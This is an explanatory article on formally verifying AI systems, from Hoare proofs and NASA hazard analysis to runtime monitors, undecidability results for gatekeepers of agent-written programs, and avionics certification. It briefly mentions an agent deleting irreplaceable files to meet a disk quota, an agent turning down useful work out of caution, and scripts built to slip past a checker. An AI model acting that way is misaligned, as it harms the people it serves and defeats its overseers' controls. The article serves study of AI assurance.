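# Verifying AI systems against must-do and must-not-do requirements: what assurance it can give

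## What does it mean to verify a system against must-do and must-not-do requirements?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets a precise list of requirements. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers use it to find bugs and security holes. Several people have proposed somewhat different ways to extend it to artificial intelligence. They would write down as axioms what an AI system must do and must never do, then either prove that the system complies or build something around it that makes it comply. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) calls the goal "verified AI", meaning AI-based systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness against requirements in mathematical form.

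### The basic terms, on one example

Suppose a hospital puts an AI agent, meaning an AI model that acts through software tools, in charge of a medicine cabinet. The agent reads each doctor's order, checks the patient's record and opens the drawer. It must answer every urgent order, which is a must-do requirement, and must never release more than the prescribed maximum, which is a must-not-do requirement. The hospital needs both because the agent could meet the second by never opening the drawer, or the first by always leaving it open.

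The two rules are axiomatic requirements, which a proof assumes but does not justify. For example, a pharmacist has to decide whether the maximum dose of a drug should be 10 milligrams or 8, because no theorem shows which is right.

A specification is the full set of requirements, written precisely enough to check a system against. "Answer every urgent order" is not precise enough until someone decides which orders count as urgent, how many minutes the agent has, and whether passing the order to a pharmacist counts as an answer. The proof also depends on environment assumptions, which are statements about the world outside the system, for instance that the patient's record is correct and that the drawer holds the tablets named on its label.

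Engineers distinguish verification, which shows that a system meets its specification, from validation, which shows that the specification is right for the purpose and the setting. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) describes verification as ensuring that "you built it right" and validation as ensuring that "you built the right thing". If the hospital's rule limits each dose but not the total, the agent can pass verification and still poison the patient when three doctors each order the maximum within an hour. Assurance is justified confidence that a claim about the system is true. Proofs, tests, reviews and years of uneventful service can each supply some of it.

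In general, a verifier proves that every behaviour of the system meets the specification if the assumptions hold. In Seshia and colleagues' formulation, the verifier takes a model S of the system, a model E of its environment and a property Φ, and determines whether S satisfies Φ in E. If S does not, the verifier typically supplies a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates Φ. *ACCESS* (2024), a paper on engineering safety-critical systems, describes the specification of a system's functions as a contract under which the system will perform those functions if its environment satisfies the assumptions.

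The claim is strong because it covers every behaviour, including responses to orders that nobody thought to try, but it holds only if its assumptions are true. If a nurse loads 5-milligram tablets into the drawer for 1-milligram tablets, the theorem is still true, but the patient gets five times the intended dose. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 through a similar mismatch. According to NASA's guidance on safety-critical software, one program gave its output in pound-force seconds to a navigation team that needed newton-seconds. Seshia and colleagues suggest choosing assumptions that the system can check while it runs, but say their own results cover only simple cases.

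### A proof about three lines of code

Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces the proof of programs to three papers, by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969. Hoare's paper, *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the notation that students still learn. In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) recalled looking for axioms like Euclid's, strong enough to let programmers write correct programs and weak enough to suit very different machines. Hoare's axioms describe what the statements of a programming language do, while in the proposal for AI the axioms are the requirements themselves. In both uses, the proof assumes the axioms without justifying them.

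Hoare wrote P {Q} R for the claim that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. P is the precondition and R the postcondition. Here is a dose check for the cabinet, in which ":=" means "takes the value of":

```
dose := ordered
if dose > max then dose := 0
released := dose
```

The program copies the ordered amount, replaces it with zero if it exceeds the maximum, and passes the result to the drawer. The claim to prove is:

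```
0 ≤ max  { the three lines }  released ≤ max
```

The main tool is Hoare's axiom of assignment. A statement can hold of x after the line "x := f" only if it holds of f before that line. This lets the prover work backwards from the postcondition.

1. After the third line, released ≤ max must hold. That line copies dose into released, so dose ≤ max must hold before it.
2. The second line therefore has to end with dose ≤ max. If dose exceeds max, the line sets dose to 0, and 0 ≤ max by the precondition. If dose does not exceed max, the line changes nothing and dose ≤ max already holds. (Hoare's paper has no rule for "if"; this argument by cases is the one textbooks now use.)
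3. The first line changes only dose, so 0 ≤ max is still true after it, whatever the doctor ordered.
4. Hoare's rule of composition joins the pieces: what holds at the end of each line is what the next line needs at its start. The claim follows.

The theorem guarantees only what it states, so it allows a release of minus five milligrams. A program that never releases anything also satisfies it, so the proof does not help with the must-do rule. As Hoare pointed out, the notation also guarantees R only if the program finishes. Hoare's worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, and its twelve-line proof is valid for every non-negative y, including y = 0, where the program subtracts zero forever. Hoare thought it was probably better to prove this "conditional" correctness and have the machine warn the user when it had to abandon the program. In a hospital, a check that hangs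 during an emergency is itself a failure, so the requirement that it produce an answer needs a separate argument. Logicians call a requirement that something never happens a safety property and a requirement that something eventually happens a liveness property, and the difference greatly affects what anyone can prove.

The proof also concerns only the text of the program. Hoare noted that the compiler, which translates the text into machine instructions, and the computer's circuits would need proofs as well. With all these proofs, confidence would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". Everything that must be right for a proof to hold of the real system is usually called the trusted base. For the cabinet, it includes the specification, the assumptions, the proof tools and the hardware. It does not include the AI model, because the three lines stand between the model and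 the drawer. The proof holds whatever amount the model requests, provided that every request passes through those lines and that max holds the right number.

### NASA's must-work and must-not-work functions

Hoare's method begins once somebody has written P and R. NASA's hazard analysis is an established procedure for working out what belongs in them. NASA's *Software Safety Guidebook* (2004) describes the preliminary version in four steps. Experts first examine the proposed system and list its hazards. They then identify at least one cause for each hazard, at least one control for each cause, and at least one way to verify each control. The guidebook advises assuming that a hazard can occur and examining its consequences, then removing it from the list later if it proves both improbable and negligible in its effects.

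To cover all aspects of safety, the engineers sort the system's functions into two classes. A must-work function has to work to prevent a hazard or another safety-related event, such as collision avoidance in an air traffic control system. A must-not-work function could create a hazard if it happened, such as power coming on while a technician services the equipment. The must-work class is narrower than the must-do requirements of a whole system because it leaves out functions that matter to the system's purpose but not to safety, such as preserving an experiment's scientific data.

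NASA's *Software Safety Analysis*, a chapter of the agency's current engineering handbook, explains how to identify must-work and must-not-work functions from a hazard report. If a listed cause is that the software fails to do something, that typically indicates a must-work function, and if the cause is that the software does something inadvertently, that typically indicates a must-not-work function. For the cabinet, releasing medicine is a must-work function because an untreated emergency is a hazard, and it is also a must-not-work function because an overdose is a hazard.

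That is consistent, because the class can depend on the system's mode or state, as it does in NASA's own examples.

| Function | Must work | Must not work |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a furnace door | while the crew changes a test sample | while the furnace is at full temperature |
| Igniting a spacecraft's motor | when it is time to fire | while the spacecraft sits in the shuttle's cargo bay |
| Deploying a solar array | after the protective fairing separates | during ascent, with the fairing still attached |
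| Releasing medicine | when an urgent order within the maximum arrives | when the order exceeds the maximum, or while staff refill the drawer |

A requirement that names the function but not the mode is therefore incomplete. The 2004 guidebook warns that specifications usually state only how critical it is that a function works, and often omit the must-not-work side, so the hazard analysis has to add it.

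The two classes of requirement can also conflict within a design. NASA tells analysts to be suspicious of a trigger that fires when any one of several conditions holds, because it is more likely to set off a must-not-work function. Requiring several conditions to hold together raises the risk that a must-work function won't run when needed. In one of the handbook's examples, software shuts off all oxygen once two of three smoke detectors in a crew cabin have reported fire for five consecutive cycles, even though supplying oxygen is itself a must-work function. The analysts accept this because a fire does damage very fast, while the crew would have about an hour and a half before the lack of oxygen hurt them, enough time to put on suits and restore the flow by hand.

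A hospital may not have that kind of margin. When an urgent order exceeds the maximum, the two rules conflict, and the three-line check resolves this by releasing nothing. Somebody has to decide beforehand that the maximum should take priority.

### How the idea reached AI

The idea came to AI research from science fiction. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from a 1942 story, forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. The law combines a must-not-do requirement with a must-do requirement. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, asked how a program could obey it with a reasonable amount of computation. One of their examples is a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

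Their remedy was a constraint called dont-disturb, which forbids the agent to make a given logical condition false. It covers only damage the agent adds, so the agent need not protect a file that was already exposed when it started. Whenever the planning program considers an action, it checks the action's effects against every constraint. If an effect might violate one, the program can show that the violation won't occur, add a step that prevents the harm (such as copying a file to tape before deleting it), or reject the action. Dont-disturb constraints override the user's orders. A milder constraint, restore, covers tidying up afterwards, and the user's orders take priority over it.

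Weld and Etzioni considered having the agent prove, in a general logic, that each action was harmless. They called this approach elegant but computationally intractable, and settled for a narrower language in which the checks take little computation. Even so, they had to assume conditions that no hospital meets: the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, nothing else changes the world, and every action has fully predictable effects. They made the least progress on Asimov's clause about inaction. They warned that an agent with a duty to prevent harm might turn down useful work and spend all its time checking for danger.

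Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, proposed proving that robots take only permissible actions and that they perform all relevant obligatory ones, "subject to ties and conflicts among available actions". Human overseers would first choose an ethical code and translate it into a deontic logic, which represents what is obligatory, permissible and forbidden. The robot's logic would also include general truths about time and action and particular facts such as a hospital's floor plan. In the terms used above, the code belongs to Φ and the floor plan to E. Where the logic could not settle a question, a human would reason about it with an interactive proof tool.

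One of their examples is similar to the medicine cabinet. If the code forbids withholding pain medication in a certain context, no robot withholds it in that context. This turns a duty to act into a ban on failing to act, but the robot still needs a reliable way to tell when a patient is in that context. Later proposals, including Guaranteed Safe AI, are intended to do the same for systems that learn from data.

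### Proof, testing and the price

Bringsjord and colleagues favoured proof because a program can pass every test so far and fail the next. Suppose a programmer mistakenly writes "dose > max + 1" in the second line of the dose check, and orders and maximums are whole numbers of milligrams from 0 to 999. Of the million possible combinations, only the 999 in which the order is exactly one milligram too high expose the mistake, so a thousand random tests would miss it more than a third of the time. An experienced tester would try the boundary first and catch it, but that depends on guessing where to look. The proof would fail at step 2 without any guessing, because dose ≤ max + 1 does not imply dose ≤ max. Testing, however, can exercise the real cabinet, with its real compiler, motor and tablets, and so expose a false assumption in the proof. Aviation standards allow for both proof and testing.

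Hoare expected the practical advantages of proof to outweigh its difficulties eventually, because testing often took more than half the time of a programming project and an error could destroy a spacecraft or an aeroplane. He also warned that proving programs would be hard even for very able programmers and might suit only quite simple designs, since reliability "can be purchased only at the price of simplicity". An AI agent is not a simple design, which raises the questions of what a proof would establish about an agent working with real orders, drawers and patients, and whether that would be worth the effort.

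## Which of these requirements can be proved or enforced in principle?

The cabinet's two rules differ in whether the record so far can be used to prove a violation. If the agent releases an overdose, the record is enough to prove the violation, and nothing later can undo it. If an urgent order has waited an hour, the record is not yet enough to prove that the agent has broken the rule "answer every urgent order", because the agent may still answer. What people can prove about a system, and what they can force it to do, depends heavily on this difference.

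### Safety and liveness

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport described the two kinds of requirement in 1977, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defined the second. The paper treats a behaviour as an infinite sequence of states, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, in which each program step leads from one state to the next. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever. For the cabinet, a state could record the waiting orders, the time and the amount released so far. A property is a set of behaviours, and a program has the property if every behaviour it can produce belongs to the set.

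A property is a safety property if every behaviour that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. For example, once an overdose has been given, nothing that happens later can satisfy "never give an overdose". A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be extended to a behaviour that satisfies it. However long an order has waited, a later answer would still satisfy "eventually answer". Hoare's conditional correctness, which requires that a program never finish with a wrong result, is a safety property, while the requirement that the program finish is a liveness property.

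Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property contains every behaviour that has no finite beginning that rules P out. The liveness property contains every behaviour in P, plus every behaviour with a finite beginning that rules P out. A behaviour in both must therefore be in P. The second set is a liveness property because every finite beginning can be continued into a behaviour in the set. If the beginning has a continuation in P, that continuation is in the set. If it has none, the beginning rules P out, so all its continuations are in the set. For "release the ordered dose exactly once", the safety property is "never release it twice" and the liveness property is "release it at least once".

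The two parts need different proofs. A safety proof usually uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, such as "dose ≤ max". A liveness proof typically uses a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever, such as the number of orders ahead of a given order in the queue.

### The two rules in symbols

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about behaviours. In it, the cabinet's rules become:

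```
□ (released ≤ max)
□ (urgent → ◇ answered)
```

The box □ means "at every moment from now on", the arrow → means "if … then", and the diamond ◇ means "now or at some later moment". The first line therefore forbids any release above the maximum, ever. The second requires that whenever an urgent order is waiting, an answer to it follows. (A full version would number the orders, so that an answer to one could not count for another.)

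The diamond sets no limit on the wait. An agent that answers every urgent order a year late satisfies the second line. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi (2012) find this troubling because designers tend to have some bound in mind when they write "eventually", even if they don't know its value. A hospital would know the value, and could write:

```
□ (urgent → ◇≤10 answered)
```

Here ◇≤10 means "within the next ten minutes". The *Bounded Response* template covers requirements of this form, such as a machine having to inform its user of a malfunction within 11 time units. The deadline turns the rule into a safety property, because once ten minutes have passed without an answer, the record proves a violation that nothing later can repair. This requires time to keep advancing in the model, since otherwise the ten minutes might never end. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, traced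 the shift to this built-in progress of time.

"Safety property" and "must-not-do requirement" therefore mean different things. A system that does nothing satisfies every rule that only forbids actions, as the dose check showed, but it breaks the ten-minute rule at the first urgent order.

Contradictory requirements make verification fail, which at least exposes the problem. If the hospital gave neither of the cabinet's rules priority, no system could meet both when an urgent order exceeded the maximum. Contradictory assumptions are harder to notice because they let the proof succeed. Suppose one engineer assumes that no urgent order ever exceeds the maximum, and another assumes that the pharmacist tests the alarm each morning by sending one that does. No environment fits both assumptions, so the claim "in every environment that fits the assumptions, the system complies" is true of any system,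 even one that ignores both rules. The proof therefore gives no assurance about the system. A simple precaution is to check whether the proof tool can derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone, or to produce one concrete run that satisfies them all.

### Enforcing a rule while the system runs

An engineer can attach a runtime monitor to a program instead of proving that the program complies. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a rule, and showed that any rule such a monitor can enforce is a safety property. The monitor can use only the steps taken so far in the current run. It therefore has to treat every partial run as possibly the final one, and it has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps.

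A typical example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and halts the program if it tries to send a message in the second state. The same design would stop the cabinet's agent from emailing anyone outside the hospital after opening a patient's record. This works only if the monitor sees every way of sending a message and the agent cannot tamper with the monitor.

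Two useful kinds of rule, confidentiality and guaranteed service, fall outside this class. Whether a public stock list reveals a patient's diagnosis depends on what the list would have contained if the diagnosis had been different, and a monitor observes only the actual run. Monitors can still enforce a stricter rule that implies confidentiality, such as the ban on sending, but this also blocks harmless messages. In Schneider's electronic commerce example of guaranteed service, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver, but the seller can still stop and deliver nothing.

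Adding a deadline to a guarantee of service turns it into a safety property, but a monitor that can only halt the program still cannot enforce it. Schneider considered a rule that nobody may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. The monitor can halt the program but not the clock, so the violation happens anyway. If the rule counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, halting does prevent the violation, but anyone still waiting does not get the resource.

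Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert their own. Their monitor holds back each action while the program continues as if the action had happened. When the held actions form an acceptable sequence, the monitor performs them all, much as a database commits a transaction. It can therefore enforce some liveness properties, such as the requirement that any run in which the program acts must eventually include an audit. A cabinet monitor could hold back "open the drawer" until the agent had written the entry in the drug register.

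The technique fails when the monitor cannot withhold an action or cannot insert one. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a program sends an email and needs the reply before the monitor can judge the whole sequence of actions. The monitor cannot hold back the email and let the program continue as if it had been sent, because no reply would arrive. A monitor also cannot insert an action that needs a secret key it lacks. Even in Ligatti and colleagues' idealised model, when there are two or more resources, these monitors cannot in general enforce the rule that a program must eventually release every resource it acquires.

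Whether a monitor can enforce the ten-minute rule depends largely on what counts as an answer. If passing the order to a pharmacist is enough, a monitor with its own timer can do that at minute eight, whatever the agent is doing. But if the answer must be a correct clinical decision, the monitor would have to make that decision itself.

### Judging a program before it runs

As long as the agent can only send requests such as "release 5 milligrams of this drug", the three-line check is enough to decide whether to allow each one. If the agent writes its own scripts, say to reorganise the drawers overnight, it is harder to decide from a script's text whether it may run.

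Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper program. The assistant writes in a language that can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory. The gatekeeper may read the code and run it for any length of time. The paper treats three rules separately: never perform a forbidden action (such as opening the safe), never let the published output depend on a secret, and eventually answer every request. For each rule, the gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and one for forbidden programs. Each entry needs a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle proves that the two rulebooks cannot both be sound and complete for any of the three rules.

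The proof starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program D could. Then someone could write a program G that runs D on G's own code, loops forever if D outputs "stops", and stops if D outputs "loops". D is wrong about G either way, so D cannot exist. If a program does stop, though, running it long enough will show that.

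Suppose a plan is "solve this puzzle, then open the safe", where solving the puzzle means running another program until it stops. This construction comes from *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021). The plan is safe exactly when the other program never stops. If the plan does open the safe, the number of the step at which it does so certifies the violation. But a rulebook that certified every safe plan and no unsafe one would also certify every program that never stops. Searching that rulebook while running the program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such rulebook exists.

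Such a plan can look ordinary. For example, a plan could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and open the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and searches up to 4 × 10¹⁸ have found none. Proving that this plan never opens the safe would therefore prove the conjecture.

For "eventually answer every request", neither rulebook can be complete. One plan responds to request number n by working on the puzzle for n steps, then hangs if it has found the solution and answers otherwise. It answers every request exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so no rulebook can certify all the compliant plans. Another plan answers only after solving the puzzle. It breaks the rule exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so no rulebook can certify all the violators either. Both rulebooks are also incomplete for confidentiality, for similar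 reasons, since two outputs that agree so far may differ later, and an output that seems to have stopped may only be slow.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, is the general result behind this. If a question is about what a program computes, and the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, then no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains an instruction to open the drawer, and these are usually easy to answer.

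Pérez-Acle also finds that the rules about visible behaviour that a certificate can always confirm are those that a finite record of events permanently settles, such as "publish a signed attestation before acting". A duty to do a particular thing at a particular point is therefore much easier to certify than an "always" or "never" rule, though the hospital may care more about a different requirement.

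### What a time limit changes

Real systems have timeouts, and with a limit of T steps, a checker can answer every one of these questions by running the plan for T steps and observing what it does. Pérez-Acle's budget theorem shows that no checker can be both always right and much faster than this. The proof uses a plan that runs the checker on the plan's own code, then opens the safe if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if it is "forbidden". If the verdict arrives early enough for the plan to act on it within T steps, the verdict is wrong. An always-correct checker must therefore take roughly T steps on that plan, even though the plan's text barely grows as T increases.

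Real computers have finite memory. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ configurations, so its behaviour must eventually repeat and every question about it is decidable. But any checker that is always correct needs a number of steps proportional to 2ᵐ on some plans, which is infeasible even for a few hundred bits.

These are worst cases, and Pérez-Acle ran simulations to see how often they arise. The main one used 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Of these, 1.6% were unsafe. A test that ran each program for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions. A 16-step test missed 2.9% of them, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. In a separate simulation, Pérez-Acle wrote a hostile plan for each of eight checkers, with budgets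 from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the plan for the full budget was right every time, and the other seven were wrong every time.

The obstruction is therefore rare among random programs but certain in a program designed to exploit it. Scripts from an AI agent are not random, and they are hostile only if the model, or someone who has manipulated it, is trying to get past the checker. The reassuring figures for random programs should not be applied to a system that might be trying to do so.

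### Admitting only programs with a proof

The main reply to all such results is that they concern arbitrary programs, and people can choose which programs to run. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no method can determine whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but argue that developers can build models that are provably aligned from the start, using proven operations. The dose check in the previous section is a small example, since its four-step proof holds even though there are other programs that nobody can classify.

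The reply is correct, and Pérez-Acle's own admission theorem makes it precise. Let P be the set of permitted plans and O the plans that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. The gatekeeper needs a set A with

```
O ⊆ A ⊆ P
```

so that A contains every plan it must admit and none it must refuse. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict exists exactly when some decidable set A fits between the two. It does not have to classify everything else, and can simply refuse it.

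Working systems already do this. The Linux kernel's verifier admits small extension programs only if it can prove them safe. In proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s, whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it is safe, and the recipient only has to check the proof, which is far easier than finding one. The puzzle plan then does no harm, because its author cannot supply a proof and the gatekeeper rejects it.

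The gatekeeper also rejects some harmless programs, and no sound rulebook can avoid this entirely. For any sound rulebook, Pérez-Acle constructs a harmless program that the rulebook omits and that is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checker. The program opens the safe if it finds a certificate for itself in the rulebook and otherwise does nothing. A sound rulebook can never contain that certificate, so the program never opens the safe.

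How many useful programs are lost depends on how crude the test for admitting them is. Pérez-Acle enumerated all deterministic machines of a simple type with three, four and five states, more than five million of them at five states, and applied the simplest sound test for each rule. For safety, admitting only machines in which the forbidden action appears nowhere let in 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. For confidentiality, admitting only machines that publish nothing let in 35.3% of the compliant machines with three states and 10.9% of those with five. For "always answers", admitting only machines without loops rejected no compliant machines. More careful methods did better on a different set, all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions. They certified 98.2% for safety and 42.6% of those with a known answer for confidentiality, with no errors.

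These percentages are weak evidence about a hospital. The cabinet's forbidden action is a wrong version of the action it exists to perform, so a list that bans the drawer instruction altogether would reject every useful script. A better list admits any script that reaches the drawer only through the three-line check. It would reject a script that opens the drawer directly, even one that never exceeds the maximum, but the agent could rewrite that script in a minute. Enforcing the prohibition this way may therefore lose few useful programs. For the duty to answer, the hospital could ban open-ended loops, which would guarantee that every script finishes, but not that it answers the order before finishing.

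### Systems that rewrite themselves

A proof about a program covers only the version that was proved. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that a self-modifying general AI system can therefore have a lasting certificate only once it has stopped changing what it computes. The central theorem is that, given a property and a rule for updating programs, under certain conditions no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will still have the property, or still lack it, after the update. The proof treats this preservation as a property of programs in its own right and applies Rice's theorem to it.

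Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can predict whether the next version will be safe, even when the current version is known to be safe. This is stronger than the theorem supports, and the paper's own example contradicts it. In that example, the property is "gives an output on every input", and the update removes every output except one, so knowing that the current version has the property is enough to know that the next one lacks it. It is still true that no algorithm can judge every possible update in advance, because a harmless program could carry the puzzle plan as its next version.

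But the reply about arbitrary programs also applies here. A developer can require a proof with each update and reject any update that lacks one. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted updates can take a system outside the theorem's scope but somewhat reduces its capacity for self-improvement, and that a system which stops for a fresh check after each change loses some availability. The paper also shows that every honest "bounded verification scheme" can be fooled indefinitely, but this result covers only schemes that observe behaviour on finitely many inputs. It is a good argument against relying on tests, but it does not apply to proofs made from the program's text.

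*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) expresses the trade-off as two conditions on a gate that accepts or rejects each change a system proposes to itself. The risk stays bounded only if the gate's probabilities of accepting an unsafe change add up to a finite total over all future changes. The system keeps improving only if the gate's probabilities of accepting a good change add up to infinity. A gate that accepts one unsafe change in a thousand, forever, fails the first condition. A gate that accepts only changes with a correct proof of safety meets it, provided the specification, the assumptions and the proof checker are right, because its probability of accepting an unsafe change is then zero. Whether it meets the second condition depends on how often a safety proof can be found for a good change.

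## What do formal methods establish in avionics, and what is established by other means?

An aviation authority must approve an airliner's design, including its software, before the airliner may carry passengers. Later changes to the software have to meet the same standard. Proofs supply some of the evidence for approval, but most of it comes from hazard assessments, reviews and tests.

### From a hazard to a line of code

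Most approvals of aircraft software are based on DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011. EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, publishes the same text as ED-12C. The standard sets objectives for each stage of development, and the manufacturer has to show that it met them. It does not prescribe one way of developing software, a point that *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by Brown, Delseny and colleagues, makes about the previous version.

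Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wing that rise after touchdown. They reduce the wing's lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels and makes the brakes more effective. The following example uses them to show a simplified chain from hazard to code.

1. Engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment. For each function and each phase of flight, they work out what would follow if the function stopped working, or worked wrongly without anyone noticing. Spoilers that stay down on a wet runway can let the aircraft run off the end, and spoilers that rise fully in flight can bring it down. In NASA's terms, extending them is a must-work function after touchdown and a must-not-work function before it.
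2. The system requirements follow from the hazards: extend the spoilers after touchdown if the pilot has armed them, and never extend them fully in the air.
3. The high-level software requirements restate this in terms of the signals that the software receives, none of which means "touchdown". One of them might be to treat the aircraft as on the ground if both main landing-gear legs are compressed, or if the main wheels are turning as fast as they would at 72 knots.
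4. The low-level requirements add detail until a programmer can write code from them without asking anything further, for instance how often to read each sensor and what to do if one fails.
5. The programmer writes the source code, a compiler translates it into executable object code, and engineers load that onto the aircraft's computer.

At each step, the engineers record which requirement each item comes from and which items implement it. They can then trace downwards to find requirements that were never implemented, and upwards to find code that no requirement calls for. Some low-level requirements, such as the interval between sensor readings, do not come from a higher-level requirement. The standard calls these derived requirements, and the safety engineers have to review them because no hazard assessment has covered them yet.

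The worst effect that a failure could have determines the software's level, and the level determines how much evidence the manufacturer owes.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | 71 | every condition, shown to change the outcome on its own |
| B | hazardous | 69 | every decision, both ways |
| C | major | 62 | every statement |
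| D | minor | 26 | no structural coverage required |
| E | none | 0 | nothing |

The levels prescribe effort and do not correspond to measured failure rates, since no feasible amount of testing could demonstrate the rates expected of aviation's most critical systems.

Engineers write the tests from the requirements, without regard to how the code is built, and include abnormal inputs as well as normal ones. Then they measure how much of the code the tests exercised, which is called structural coverage. If some code never ran, Brown and colleagues explain, either a test is missing, or a requirement is missing, or the code is dead or deactivated. The ground rule in step 3 could become this line of code:

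```
on_ground := (left_leg and right_leg) or fast_wheels
```

One test is enough to execute the line, which satisfies level C, and two tests can make it come out both true and false, which satisfies level B. Level A takes at least four:

| Left leg compressed | Right leg compressed | Wheels fast | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | on the ground |
| no | yes | no | not on the ground |
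| yes | no | no | not on the ground |
| no | yes | yes | on the ground |

The first two rows differ only in the left leg and give different results, so the left leg can change the result on its own. The first and third rows show the same for the right leg, and the second and fourth rows show it for the wheels.

Tests can achieve full coverage and still miss errors in the code. If the medicine cabinet's check mistakenly used "dose > max + 1", testing it with orders of 5 and 20 milligrams against a maximum of 10 would meet the level A criterion for that decision, and both tests would pass. Coverage helps find gaps in a set of tests, but it provides little evidence that the tests were well chosen.

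### What a proof may replace

DO-178B, published in 1992, mentioned formal methods only briefly, as a possible alternative. DO-333, the formal methods supplement that RTCA issued alongside DO-178C, set out how a manufacturer can use a proof as evidence. Brown and colleagues, who helped draft the supplement, described its contents in 2010, while it was still being prepared.

| What the manufacturer has to show | Usual evidence | Can a proof replace it? |
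|---|---|---|
| Low-level requirements comply with high-level ones | review | yes, if both are in a formal notation |
| Requirements do not contradict one another | review | yes, if they are in a formal notation |
| Source code complies with its requirements | review | yes |
| The program stays within its time and memory | test | yes |
| The executable code does what the requirements say | test | in part |
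| A derived requirement is right and has a reason to exist | review | no |
| A formal requirement captures the English one | review or analysis | no |

Brown and colleagues also point out that a proof may verify a requirement containing "always" or "never", which a finite set of tests generally cannot do. These requirements are the safety properties described in the previous section, and the supplement is most useful for them because they are the hardest to verify by testing.

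The supplement requires the method to be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false. A sound method may still fail to reach an answer or raise false alarms. The manufacturer must also justify every assumption behind the proof. If the proof concerns source code, the manufacturer must show that the property still holds in the object code, because that is the code the aircraft runs. Even then, the manufacturer must still test the executable code, and Brown and colleagues expected testing to remain the primary means of verifying it.

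Structural coverage measures tests, so a formal proof needs a substitute for it. A proof covers every case of the requirement it concerns, but it does not reveal missing requirements. The proposed guidance therefore asks for evidence that the requirements are complete. They must specify an output for every input condition and an input condition for every output. The manufacturer must also look for unintended data flows and dead code, and must use structural coverage if it cannot demonstrate completeness.

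The ground rule passes this test of completeness. It gives an answer for all eight combinations of left leg, right leg and wheels.

### The tools Airbus uses

Airbus engineers were among the first to use such proofs on production software. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) summarises a toolset that Atki and colleagues at Airbus described. Some of the tools were in use at the time, and others were under consideration.

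Engineers use Frama-C to prove that individual C functions meet their specifications. They write a precondition and a postcondition for each function, much as in Hoare's notation, and the tool turns them into logical statements for an automatic solver. The solver proves 95% of these statements, and the engineers have to help with the rest. These proofs partly replace unit testing, in which engineers run each function separately on chosen inputs.

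Astrée looks for run-time errors, such as arithmetic overflow or access to memory outside an array, across a whole program. It needs no postconditions, because the C standard already defines these errors. It uses abstract interpretation, which tracks a simplified description of all the values a variable could take. If an order lies between 0 and 999 milligrams, the simplest description records only that range. The analysis then computes that "ordered minus ordered" lies between −999 and 999, although the answer is always 0, and may warn of an error that cannot happen. The approximation never leaves out a possible value, so a program that passes is free of these errors. The descriptions must be precise enough to keep false alarms rare, and Urban and Miné report very few on programs of up to a few million lines. Astrée's developers reported that in 2003 it proved the A340's primary flight control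 software, 132,000 lines of C, free of run-time errors.

Two more tools analyze the compiled program: aiT computes an upper limit on its running time, and StackAnalyzer computes one on its use of stack memory. aiT's limit covers every path through the program, including slow ones that engineers can miss when they measure running time. If the limit is within the deadline, it proves that the program meets the must-do requirement of finishing in time, for the processor that aiT models. Another tool, Fluctuat, bounds the rounding errors in numerical code.

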